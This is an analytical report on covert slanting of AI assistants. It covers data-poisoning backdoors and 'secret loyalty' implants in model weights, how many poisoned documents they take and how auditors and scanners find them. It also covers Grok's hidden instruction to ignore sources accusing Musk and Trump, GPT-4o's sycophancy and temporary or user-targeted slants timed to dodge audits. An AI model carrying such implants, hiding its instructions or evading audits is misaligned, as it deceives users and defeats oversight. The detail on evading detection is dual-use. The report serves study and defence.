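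The comparison in *ToxScreen* does not show how often an unmodified model criticises Musk when asked about him, and some of the negative answers in the table would probably have appeared anyway. The same models scored between 0% and 3% on questions unrelated to Musk, but the judge counted only negativity towards him, so those scores were bound to be close to zero.

The slant was also crude. When asked to explain Tesla's "gigafactories", one model turned to broken promises and erratic management. Anybody who asked that model a dozen questions about Musk would notice. Hughes and colleagues still call this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because there is no special word for a scanner to find and a defender who does not suspect Musk has no reason to look. The implant is therefore easy to find only for a defender who knows which name to test. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had already proposed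 testing a list of candidate names to see whether a model treats any of them differently. The list need not be endless, because only so many states, companies and powerful people could plausibly arrange an implant.

An implant can also respond to triggers its maker didn't intend. Hughes and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained phrases referring to Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered this behavior, in up to 97% of cases. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general, not just Biden. An operator who edits a list of sources, by contrast, knows exactly which sites are on it.

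### Getting an implant into a model

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of mostly public text. In post-training, developers use smaller, selected sets of examples to turn it into an assistant. An attacker can try to poison the data at either stage.

An outsider can try to poison the pretraining data by publishing text and hoping that a developer collects it. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, which users could later exploit to get around the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. But an outsider can't control whether the text survives the developer's filters, enters the training set or has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this method "spray and pray". Poisoning the post-training data is more likely to succeed, partly because developers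 may check those data less carefully, but in most cases it requires an insider. An insider risks prosecution and, unlike an outsider, leaves records of access.

An implant need not take much text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

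The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger counted as a working backdoor. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

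The finding does not show that 250 web pages could make a commercial assistant favour a political party, though it has become a standard warning about public training data. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives realistic post-training, and they say they had not demonstrated a complete attack. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

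Later work adds to these doubts. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depends on its size and on how far training has progressed, so the number of poisoned documents needed may be less constant than it first appeared. Harmful actions also seem harder to install than gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts when 0.01% or less of the data was poisoned, and on about 20% when 0.1% was poisoned. Those experiments had only one run per setting.

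The most relevant test for opinions is *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), in which researchers added propaganda favouring one of two named entities to public discussions in the training data, then measured how often the model preferred that entity. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose from 55.3% to 73.9% when propaganda made up 0.1% of the tokens. Training the model as an assistant reduced the gain over a clean model from 18.6 points to 7.4. In larger models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect survived assistant training.

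Even the largest of these models is very small by current standards, so the trend may not continue. If it does, ordinary post-training will remove most of the effect of an outsider's propaganda. The outsider would also need a lot of propaganda. Banerjee and Aarne assume that a leading model might train on 100 trillion tokens, so the lowest rate in the propaganda study, 0.001%, would be a billion tokens. In the smallest model, that rate moved the preference by only 3 points before post-training and 1.8 after it.

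An outsider also has to wait for a developer to collect the text, finish both stages of training and release the model. Someone who wants to influence a vote on emissions limits next month can't do it through a model that comes out next year, and can't revise the implant if the political situation changes in the meantime. An operator with an open model can avoid most of the delay by giving it a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, and deploying it at once. Suspicion would then fall on the operator, much as it would over a slanted list of sources.

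An implant can be hard to remove. Microsoft notes that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors that Anthropic researchers had put into test models. Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components of a network, which reduced the success rate of a backdoor that switches off refusals from 21% to 10% or less. The model kept about three quarters of its score on a test of general knowledge. A backdoor that made the tone of answers negative was harder to remove and still worked in 26% of cases, down from 46%, with a similar loss of general knowledge. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised training method that improved removal even when the defender did not know the trigger, although no method can certify that a model is clean.

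### Why a loyalty costs more than a backdoor

A simple backdoor requires the model to learn only one association, but a general loyalty requires several abilities. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the model has to know who the principal is and what would help them, recognise an opportunity in a conversation nobody planned for, judge whether acting would reveal its loyalty, and choose what to do. The training set has to cover enough different situations for these abilities to carry over to new ones.

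Lamerton and Roger compared a simple backdoor with a narrow loyalty, using the same base model and training method. The backdoor, which made a 7-billion-parameter model profess love for a politician after a set phrase, worked every time after 896 training samples. The loyalty, which made the model encourage users to take extreme action that would benefit the politician, needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations and then appeared in about 70% of the cases where it should have. That rate was almost identical in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

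The table compares these results with the others. The experiments used different methods and measures of success, so only large gaps in the results mean much.

| Implant | Stage of training | Training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 250 poisoned documents | Worked in every model up to 13 billion parameters |
| Set sentence after a trigger (Lamerton and Roger) | Fine-tuning | 896 samples | 100% |
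| Negative answers about Musk (Hughes and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | At most 592 poisoned examples | 55% to 100% |
| Narrow loyalty to a politician (Lamerton and Roger) | Fine-tuning | About 60,000 conversations | About 70% |

If the actor can fine-tune the model, training in a constant slant about one person therefore takes almost as little effort as a simple backdoor. Training the model to use judgment and be selective takes more. Nobody has yet published a model with the broadest kind of loyalty, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether current methods could produce one. Some research suggests that models can learn surprisingly broad goals from little data, so the effort required may be less than Lamerton and Roger's figures imply.

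For now, the amount of data an implant requires helps defenders. An actor who needs 60,000 conversations has to write, store and submit them, which leaves far more for an investigator to find than a few hundred documents would.

### What training leaves behind

Training data are the most direct evidence, because they can show what somebody tried to teach the model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and rate how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are small, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

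That test was fairly easy, because the poisoned conversations encouraged political violence. A one-sided passage on corporate tax would not look odd to someone reading the training set. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which poisoned data got past a filter designed to detect that exact kind of poisoning. An insider may also delete the data afterwards.

Even an imperfect filter forces an attacker to publish more poisoned text. If it catches 99.9% of that text, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through has to publish 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only 0.00029% of a leading model's training data, and they take it as a sign of how accurate filters must be. Publishing that many documents is also a much bigger operation than publishing 250, and more people would have a chance to notice it. The calculation assumes that the filter never discards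 good text. In practice a strict filter discards a good deal of it, which makes the model worse, so developers have a reason not to set the filter too strictly.

Developers can also keep records of the training itself, including copies of the weights saved during a run, known as checkpoints. An investigator could test the checkpoints in sequence to find when a behaviour first appeared, then look up which data the model had just been trained on. Access logs can show who changed a dataset and who approved a release. As with the records of a retrieval system, these help only if somebody kept them and the suspect could not edit them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can alter and requiring more than one person to approve a change, but they warn that senior executives can often override such controls.

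Signing a weight file protects against someone later swapping it for a poisoned version. The developer computes a short code, called a hash, from the weights and signs it. A swapped file won't match the code. A match proves only that the file hasn't changed since the developer signed it. If the training data was already poisoned, the developer will have signed a file that contains the implant. The method also works poorly during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

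A complete history would avoid some of these gaps, but Banerjee and Aarne doubt that keeping one is practical at present. Saving the weights, data and settings at every step would take an enormous amount of storage. Training also involves some randomness, so auditors can't repeat a run and check that they get the same model. Apart from the weights, which every model has, many of these traces therefore exist only at developers that have decided to pay for them.

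### Searching the weights

Researchers have tested how well auditors can find an implant by planting one and asking others to look for it. In a 2025 exercise run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective that the organisers had trained into a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, who describe that exercise in *AuditBench* (2026), built a larger, automated version. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and made them unlikely to disclose the behaviour when asked. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and scepticism towards laws that regulate AI.

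An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best extra tool, which used a second model to generate many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, but the agent ran on a small model from 2025, so the figures probably understate what a good auditor could manage today.

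Tools that examine a model's internal workings were less useful on average, but they helped greatly on some subjects. In one version of the model with the bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts through conversation alone. With a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable topics, it succeeded in eight, because topics such as AI governance showed up and gave it a place to look. With a tool that describes the activity in plain language, it succeeded in 14. Political slants like this one are the most relevant to a comparison with slanted sources, and auditors seem to find them readily once they have a hint of the subject.

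Tests of outputs alone have missed some implants, including most of those that Lamerton and Roger planted. Such tests can also produce false alarms. When an auditing program set up conversations designed to bring out the implanted loyalty, the smallest of Lamerton and Roger's base models gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of them before any loyalty training. Auditors therefore need an unmodified model for comparison, and they often don't have one.

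Other tools look for the trigger. Microsoft's scanner works because a model tends to memorise the examples that installed its backdoor. Given the right prompts, the model will repeat fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. Those backdoors produced a fixed response. The scanner works less well when the response varies, as slanted answers to different questions would. It also needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

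Hughes and colleagues gave the defender the weights and a description of the suspected behaviour, but no training data and no clean model. They tried about 24,000 possible triggers and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and among the top three in 17, but they had put it on the list themselves, which an actual defender could not do. Three other, more elaborate search methods never found it. They also came across an easy-to-check warning sign. Models with a trained slant scored up to 10% differently from clean models on a standard test of truthfulness, while their other abilities barely changed.

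A backdoor is easier to recognise in action than to find beforehand. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that patterns inside models with 1 and 8 billion parameters separated prompts containing a trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. An operator could monitor for such patterns while the model is in use. However, the researchers knew the trigger, and the backdoor only changed the language of the answer, so monitoring for an unknown political slant would be harder.

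Any implant that passes today's audits could still be found later, because the evidence in the weights does not fade. In 2024 researchers published a copy of the "deployment" backdoor in Llama 2, a model from 2023. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports results on that file from a search method that did not exist in 2024. Phrases about deployment ranked highest, although none of them triggered the backdoor. Anyone can repeat the search on a published model. For a closed model, only the developer or someone with the developer's permission can do so, and only if the developer has kept the file.

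## Slants that are temporary or reach only some users

An implant stays in the weights, but an operator can add a slanted source rule and delete it a day later, or apply it to only some users. An auditor who tests the assistant on the wrong day or from the wrong account will find nothing. The advantage to a covert actor is limited, because deleted rules often leave traces and restricting who sees the slant also reduces how many people it persuades.

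### Changing a rule and changing a model

An operator's software sends the model its system prompt with every request and applies any list of permitted or blocked sites to every search. An edit to either therefore takes effect at the next query, and the operator can undo it just as quickly, leaving the model with no memory of the earlier version.

Changing a model's weights means training, testing and releasing a new version. Each ChatGPT update needs a new round of post-training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff then run automated tests, check the model's safety and have experts try it. They also compare it with the existing version on a small group of users. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year.

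One of those updates, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, went wrong and made GPT-4o flatter people and encourage their doubts and impulses. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

A company that has kept the older version can withdraw altered weights within about a day, so weights and prompts differ more in how long it takes to introduce a slant than in how long it takes to remove one. But restoring old weights also discards every improvement in the update, which colleagues would notice, while deleting one line from a prompt removes only the slant.

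### Grok's instructions about sources

The clearest public example of a short-lived source rule comes from xAI. Within days of its release in February 2025, Grok 3 was naming Elon Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, the social network he owns. On 23 February, users reported that xAI had instructed the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to eWeek, the line appeared when a user asked Grok to print all the instructions it followed when answering a question about the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. A post reproduced by the Latin Times shows the line in the part of the prompt that deals with search results.

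Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed the instruction the same day. He said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that xAI withdrew it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk had no part in it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI's review process had missed the change before a larger update went out.

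Babuschkin also argued that the discovery showed the value of leaving the prompts open to users. But The Decoder pointed out that the prompt instructed Grok never to display it. Babuschkin said this was only to keep the text out of ordinary answers.

The instruction seems to have softened Grok's answers without reversing them. Euronews (2025) describes an archived conversation from while it was in force, in which Grok said it lacked the data to name the biggest spreader of disinformation but still called Musk "a notable contender". After xAI removed the instruction, Grok named him outright. The model had presumably learned about the accusations in training, or found them in sources it did not treat as covered by the instruction. But one archived conversation is weak evidence, because Grok's answers varied anyway.

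Grok's answer had changed again by 13 April. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both replied that the biggest spreader was hard to identify, even when The Decoder rephrased the question. The outlet took this consistency as a sign that the change was intentional. This time nobody produced an instruction, so outsiders could not tell whether xAI had changed the prompt, the sources or the weights, or whether the search results had shifted. The February rule was easy to expose because it named, in plain English, the people it protected. A list of blocked sources or a change in ranking would not have appeared in the text that Grok recited.

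In July 2025, xAI changed its instructions about sources several times in ten days. The dates below come from *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

| Date in 2025 | Instruction to Grok |
|---|---|
| May | Do not automatically defer to mainstream authority or media |
| 6 or 7 July | Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and do not avoid "politically incorrect" claims that have support |
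| Days later | xAI temporarily withdraws the "politically incorrect" line after Grok praises Hitler |
| 11 July | Do not blindly trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media |
| 15 July | xAI restores an earlier prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers |

An auditor who tested Grok on the 5th, 7th and 12th would have been testing it under three different sets of instructions. Retraining a model that often would have been impractical. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that editing a system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly without a full update.

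The New York Times measured the effect by giving Grok old versions of the prompt and asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Answers on social issues such as abortion still leaned left. The prompts also contained instructions about tone and political correctness, so the test does not show how much of the shift came from distrust of the media.

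These instructions were not covert in the way the February one was, because xAI published its prompts. Some of the wording was even-handed. According to The Decoder, xAI told Grok 4 in its prompt to look for sources representing all sides of contentious subjects, but also warned it that media viewpoints may be biased. The July changes show how an operator can steer an assistant with a few lines of text, whether or not the operator means to hide them.

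### What a withdrawal leaves behind

The New York Times could run its test because somebody had kept the old prompts and xAI still offered developers access to the model. Deleting an instruction stops its effect on users, but anyone with a copy and access to the model can still test it. Screenshots and archived conversations also survive, though they are weaker evidence than the prompt itself because a screenshot is easy to fake and a model can misstate its own instructions. In February, Babuschkin's confirmation resolved those doubts.

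A company's published history of its prompts may be incomplete. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts in July, it blamed a passage telling the model not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The software developer Simon Willison found that this passage was missing from xAI's published prompt history. He noted that staff updated the history by hand and recommended automating this. An instruction added and removed between two manual updates would never appear in the public record, although the company's internal logs might still contain it.

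Outsiders have much less power to withdraw a slant. They can delete their own pages, but not the copies that search suppliers store or that other sites republish. In *Talking points*, an investigation for ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) reports that ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani site's copy of an English-language article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about alleged Ukrainian war crimes. The same copy appeared in answers to Italian, Spanish and German prompts. RT could not have removed this copy by deleting the original. Such copies help a campaign that wants lasting influence, but they are a problem for one that wants to be able to hide what it did.

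### How much answers vary between users

A slant aimed at only some users is harder to spot because the other users' answers already differ from one another. Researchers have studied this variation in search engines for more than a decade, and more recently in AI assistants.

In *Location, Location, Location*, Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues measured how location affected Google search results in 2015. They sent 240 queries from 59 locations, ranging from voting districts in Cleveland's county to points in 22 states. They sent each query twice at the same moment so that they could subtract the differences that occur between identical searches. For local queries such as "bank" or "hospital", 18% to 34% of the results varied with location. For politicians' names and controversial subjects such as abortion, the differences were so close to those between identical searches that the researchers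 could not confidently attribute them to location.

A user's history can also affect their search results. Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022), in *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, simulated 150 users with different politics and browsing habits in 25 American cities. The simulated users got substantially different results for the same election queries. Google favoured local news and sites that a user had visited before, but did not generally favour sites that shared the user's ideology. However, *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict, cites recent studies in which a user's political leaning did influence the slant of the results, especially among top news stories.

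For AI assistants, Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, used the same method of paired requests in October 2026. They collected 31,200 answers to 300 questions and compared the sites that each answer cited. If A and B are the sets of sites cited in two answers, their overlap is

J(A, B) = (number of sites in both) / (number of sites in either)

The effect of location is then

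L = J(same place, asked twice) − J(two different places)

An L of zero means changing the user's location changes the sources no more than repeating the question does. In the table, "declared" means the application gave ChatGPT the user's location, and "network" means the connection reached Gemini from a different country.

| Type of question | ChatGPT, two US cities (declared) | ChatGPT, two countries (declared) | Gemini, two countries (network) |
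|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for something nearby | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Answer depends on the place | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Not local | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT's sources varied from city to city when the answer depended on location, but hardly at all otherwise. If an operator slanted its sources on a national question in just one city, the change would stand out. Gemini's sources differed between countries even for questions like which robot vacuum is best, so a slant aimed at one country would be harder to notice there. All the questions were commercial or practical, so it is unknown how much sources vary on political ones.

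Chen and Koudas sent their questions through the developer API, where the country of the connection did not affect ChatGPT's answers. On the consumer website, it did. For *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) used the website from Berlin in August 2026 to ask, in Turkish, for accounting software for freelancers. Five of the six answers were in Turkish but named German products. The same question from Istanbul produced only Turkish products. An auditor who tests only through the API could therefore miss a slant that depends on a website user's connection.

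Żatuchin also varied the language while keeping the connection in Tallinn. An Estonian product appeared in all six answers in Estonian, four in Russian and none in English. For project management software, however, no answer named a domestic product in any language or city. The samples are small, but they show how completely an innocent difference in language can change a list of recommendations.

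ISD's investigation found that language made much less difference on a political subject. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, for 300 answers in all. About 18% cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state. Spanish and Italian had 12 such answers out of 60 each, and German and French had 9 out of 60 each, a gap that could easily be chance.

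The wording of the question mattered more. Sources attributed to the Russian state appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for leading questions and 24% for requests for evidence to support a fixed opinion. The researchers used new accounts and connected through countries where people speak each language, which kept their search histories from affecting the results. But because language and country changed together, the test can't separate their effects.

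Another study found that two assistants answered very differently depending on the language. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, asked six chatbots seven questions about well-documented facts of the war. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86%) and refused to answer six of the same seven questions in English. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers (29%).

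### Rules that apply in one region

Some differences between regions are deliberate, lawful and public. In March 2022 the European Union banned the broadcasting of RT and Sputnik, another Russian state outlet. In an email to technology companies, the European Commission (2022) said that search results delivered to users in the EU must not include links to the two outlets or any of their content. The Commission called this an informal position that did not bind it, but an operator could secretly apply the same kind of rule, using one index for everyone and removing certain sites for people in certain countries.

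Under the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), updated in July, the rule now also covers new domains that the banned outlets control or that somebody uses to get around the ban. Following a court ruling, it also covers anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public.

Chatbots have not applied the ban reliably. In June and August 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked several of them for material from the banned outlets. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it, Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. The results suggest that keeping a set of sources away from one region's users, whether openly or in secret, takes continuous work, particularly when other sites repost the articles. They do not show how often an ordinary question about Ukraine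 would bring up the banned material, because the testers asked for it.

Companies can also adapt a model's weights to a country. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reports that OpenAI was working on a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped this version would follow the monarchy's political line. The global version would remain available there, with notices where local law restricts an answer.

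OpenAI set out its own limits the same day in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Under this policy, localisation in its consumer products may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. ChatGPT is also supposed to tell users what type of information it has left out for legal reasons, and why. As long as OpenAI keeps this policy, an unexplained gap in the sources for one country would breach it, which gives auditors something definite to test.

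### Telling a targeted slant from ordinary variation

Users in a coal-mining region who ask about limits on carbon emissions might receive more articles about job losses than users elsewhere. An ordinary search engine that favours local news could produce this result, because local newspapers cover mining jobs more closely. An investigator would first need to measure how much the sources vary when the same user asks twice, and then check whether the gap between regions is larger. The next step would be to check which side the gap favours on different subjects. A preference for local news should help different sides depending on the subject, whereas a deliberate slant should keep helping the same side, even on questions where location is irrelevant.

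Even a slant in a consistent direction does not prove intent. DeepSeek used the Kremlin's terms only in Russian, but Samokhodskyi suggests that this can happen when state media dominate the Russian text a model learns from. Alice offers stronger evidence of intent. Asked in English whether Ukraine had staged the massacre at Bucha, it began with a correct answer, then replaced it with a refusal. Something in the system evidently acted on the answer after the model had written it. This was probably an output filter rather than a choice of sources, so giving the model better documents would not have helped.

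Different versions of a product can also carry different slants. xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without the instructions it used on X, and that version gave much more neutral answers to the New York Times's 41 questions. The difference suggests that xAI's instructions caused the slant. Auditors testing the business version would have learned little about what people on X were reading.

### What an implant can know about a user

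An implant can be selective too, but it can react only to what the model can infer from its input. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack on American software in which the model recognises its target from coding conventions, such as the style of the comments. They also consider an implant that would act less often because it needs two signs at once, such as American code and the name of a particular company.

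A model can usually identify the language a user writes in, and can often infer the user's profession or politics. The operator's software may also supply the city or date. The model has no access to the internet connection, payment details or account number unless the operator passes them on. Someone who poisons a model before release can't be sure which of these details later operators will provide. The condition that triggers the slant may also turn out broader than intended, as it did when an implant built around Joe Biden's name was also triggered by other presidents.

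An operator's software already has users' account and connection data and can use it to select them by an exact rule, such as one in twenty or everyone in a certain district. It could also send those users to a different set of weights. OpenAI's trials of new models on small groups of users show that companies can do this. An implant in those weights would not need to recognise anybody, because the software would already have selected the users. That software and its logs would then be as important to an investigator as the weights.

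### How many tests it takes to find a rare slant

Suppose a slant reaches 5% of users and is active 10% of the time. A test from a random user at a random moment meets it with probability

q = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

If the tests are independent, the probability that all n of them miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to fall to 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

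With q = 0.005, that comes to about 600 tests. An automated audit can easily repeat a question that many times. Making the tests independent is harder, because tests run on the same day or from the same account succeed or fail together.

If the slant is active on one day in ten, a one-day audit misses it at least 90% of the time, however many tests the auditor runs. Suppose the auditor spreads the work over d days, with m tests a day from different users, and each day has the same one-in-ten chance of being active. The probability of missing the slant is then

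(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95ᵐ)ᵈ

The first term is the chance that a given day is inactive. The second is the chance that the day is active but all m users fall outside the targeted 5%. The table applies the formula to the same 600 tests, arranged in different ways.

| Schedule | Chance of missing the slant |
|---|---|
| 600 tests on 1 day | 90% |
| 60 tests a day for 10 days | 37% |
| 20 tests a day for 30 days | 14% |
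| 6 tests a day for 100 days | 7% |

If an operator permanently assigns 5% of accounts to the slanted version, an auditor who uses one randomly chosen account has a 95% chance of never seeing it, even over several years. With 59 randomly chosen accounts, the auditor has a 95% chance of including at least one slanted account. But new accounts, like those ISD used, are not a random sample, and an operator could leave them out of the slanted group.

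These figures also assume that the auditor recognises a slanted answer on sight, but a lean towards one side shows only in comparison with other answers. Kim and colleagues' experiment yields an estimate that slanted documents would raise Llama 405B's share of conservative answers from 25% to 70%. The auditor would need about 15 answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level. For Gemma 27B, where the share would rise from 49% to 53%, the auditor would need roughly 2,400 from each.

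Those numbers apply when the auditor knows which answers belong to the slanted group. If the auditor pools all the answers, a 45-point shift in 0.5% of them moves the average by about 0.2 points, which is too little to notice. The auditor has to compare days, places and accounts instead of averaging across them.

An implant in the weights that activates only under certain conditions is as hard to find with random questions as a source slant that reaches only some users. But the implant stays in the file, so anyone who has the weights can test possible languages, places and dates in an afternoon. If the operator switches off a source rule the day before an audit, the auditor tests a system that no longer contains it. Only the change records, a saved copy of the rule or answers collected while it was active can reveal it.

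Concealing the slant this way also limits its reach. NOTUS cites an estimate that Americans may ask chatbots about 650,000 political questions a week. Even if all of them went to one assistant, a slant with q = 0.005 would affect only about 3,250 answers a week. That might be enough for the actor if the affected users were undecided voters in a close district in the last week of a campaign. But auditors can also identify close districts and election dates, and if they test in those places at those times, their chance of encountering the slant is far higher than 0.5%.

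## Whether "the sources said so" can be disproved

An auditor who tests in the right place on the right day may catch an assistant giving a plainly one-sided answer and record the pages it cited. The operator can still reply that the assistant only repeated what it found. Investigators can sometimes disprove this, but seldom from the answer and its citations alone. They usually need records from the operator or a search supplier, and companies don't keep those forever.

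### Three separate denials

An operator who says "the sources said so" may be denying that the answer is slanted, that the operator caused the slant, or that anyone intended it. An investigator can show a slant by comparing answers. To show that the operator caused it, the investigator has to know something about the system, such as which sites a domain list excludes and how the answer changes without that list. The evidence of intent is mostly people's instructions, their messages, and choices that make sense only as ways to slant the answer.

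Suppose an assistant answers the question about carbon limits and cites five pages, four of them from industry associations that oppose the limits. Any reader can count these sources, so it would be hard for the operator to call the answer balanced. If the slant came from the weights and the assistant cited nothing, readers couldn't make this check.

The same citations help the operator deny causing or intending the slant. The pages are real, the associations wrote them, and a reader who opens one will find support for the sentence beside it. The slant could also have an innocent cause, since the associations may publish more about the subject than anybody else, or the search supplier may rank their sites highly. The citations can't rule out either explanation, because they don't show which pages, if any, a filter removed.

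An operator can also admit that an instruction existed but deny responsibility for it. xAI did this in February 2025, when it confirmed Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump but blamed an employee. The admission established what Grok had been instructed to do, but not who at the company had wanted it.

Slanted pages published by an outsider are public, so the outsider will probably offer a different defense, saying that the pages were for human readers or that they didn't change any assistant's answers.

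### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

In July 2025 the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4 about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* reports that 54 of the 64 citations in Grok's answer concerned Elon Musk's views. According to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, TechCrunch also saw Grok search for Musk's views on immigration and abortion, but not on harmless subjects.

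In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes repeating the test from his own account, asking which side of the conflict Grok supported and demanding a one-word answer. On the first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". Because Grok displayed its searches, nobody could seriously claim that it had chosen its sources evenly, and xAI made no such claim.

Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended Grok to consult Musk's opinions. When he asked Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, neither mentioned Musk. The prompt also allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to users who asked, which made him doubt that xAI was hiding an instruction to consult Musk. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it looked up Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own.

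Some of the other tests support Willison's guess. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". A model looking for an opinion of its own might do both, but a model instructed to follow Musk probably wouldn't. However, the reasoning Grok displayed to Willison gave Musk's influence as the reason for searching for his views and didn't mention that he owns xAI. This counts only slightly against Willison's guess, because displayed reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model does something.

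xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. When a user asked what Grok thought, xAI wrote, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion. But because it knew that it was Grok 4 from xAI, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to answer from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A few days before, it had written in a comment in the prompt that the behaviour was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). If the model itself needed fixing, at least part of the habit was in its weights.

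Neither Willison nor xAI explained why training had produced a model that based its opinions on those of the company's owner. The model may have learned the connection from the many web pages that mention Grok, xAI and Musk together, or somebody at xAI may have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk. Either explanation is consistent with the same searches, citations and innocent-looking prompt. Training records might show which is right, but The Decoder noted that xAI had not published a system card for Grok 4, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and testing.

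The news agency AFP asked Grok whether it had instructions to consult Musk, and Grok denied it, according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. The denial adds little evidence, because a model can read its prompt but has no record of how developers trained it.

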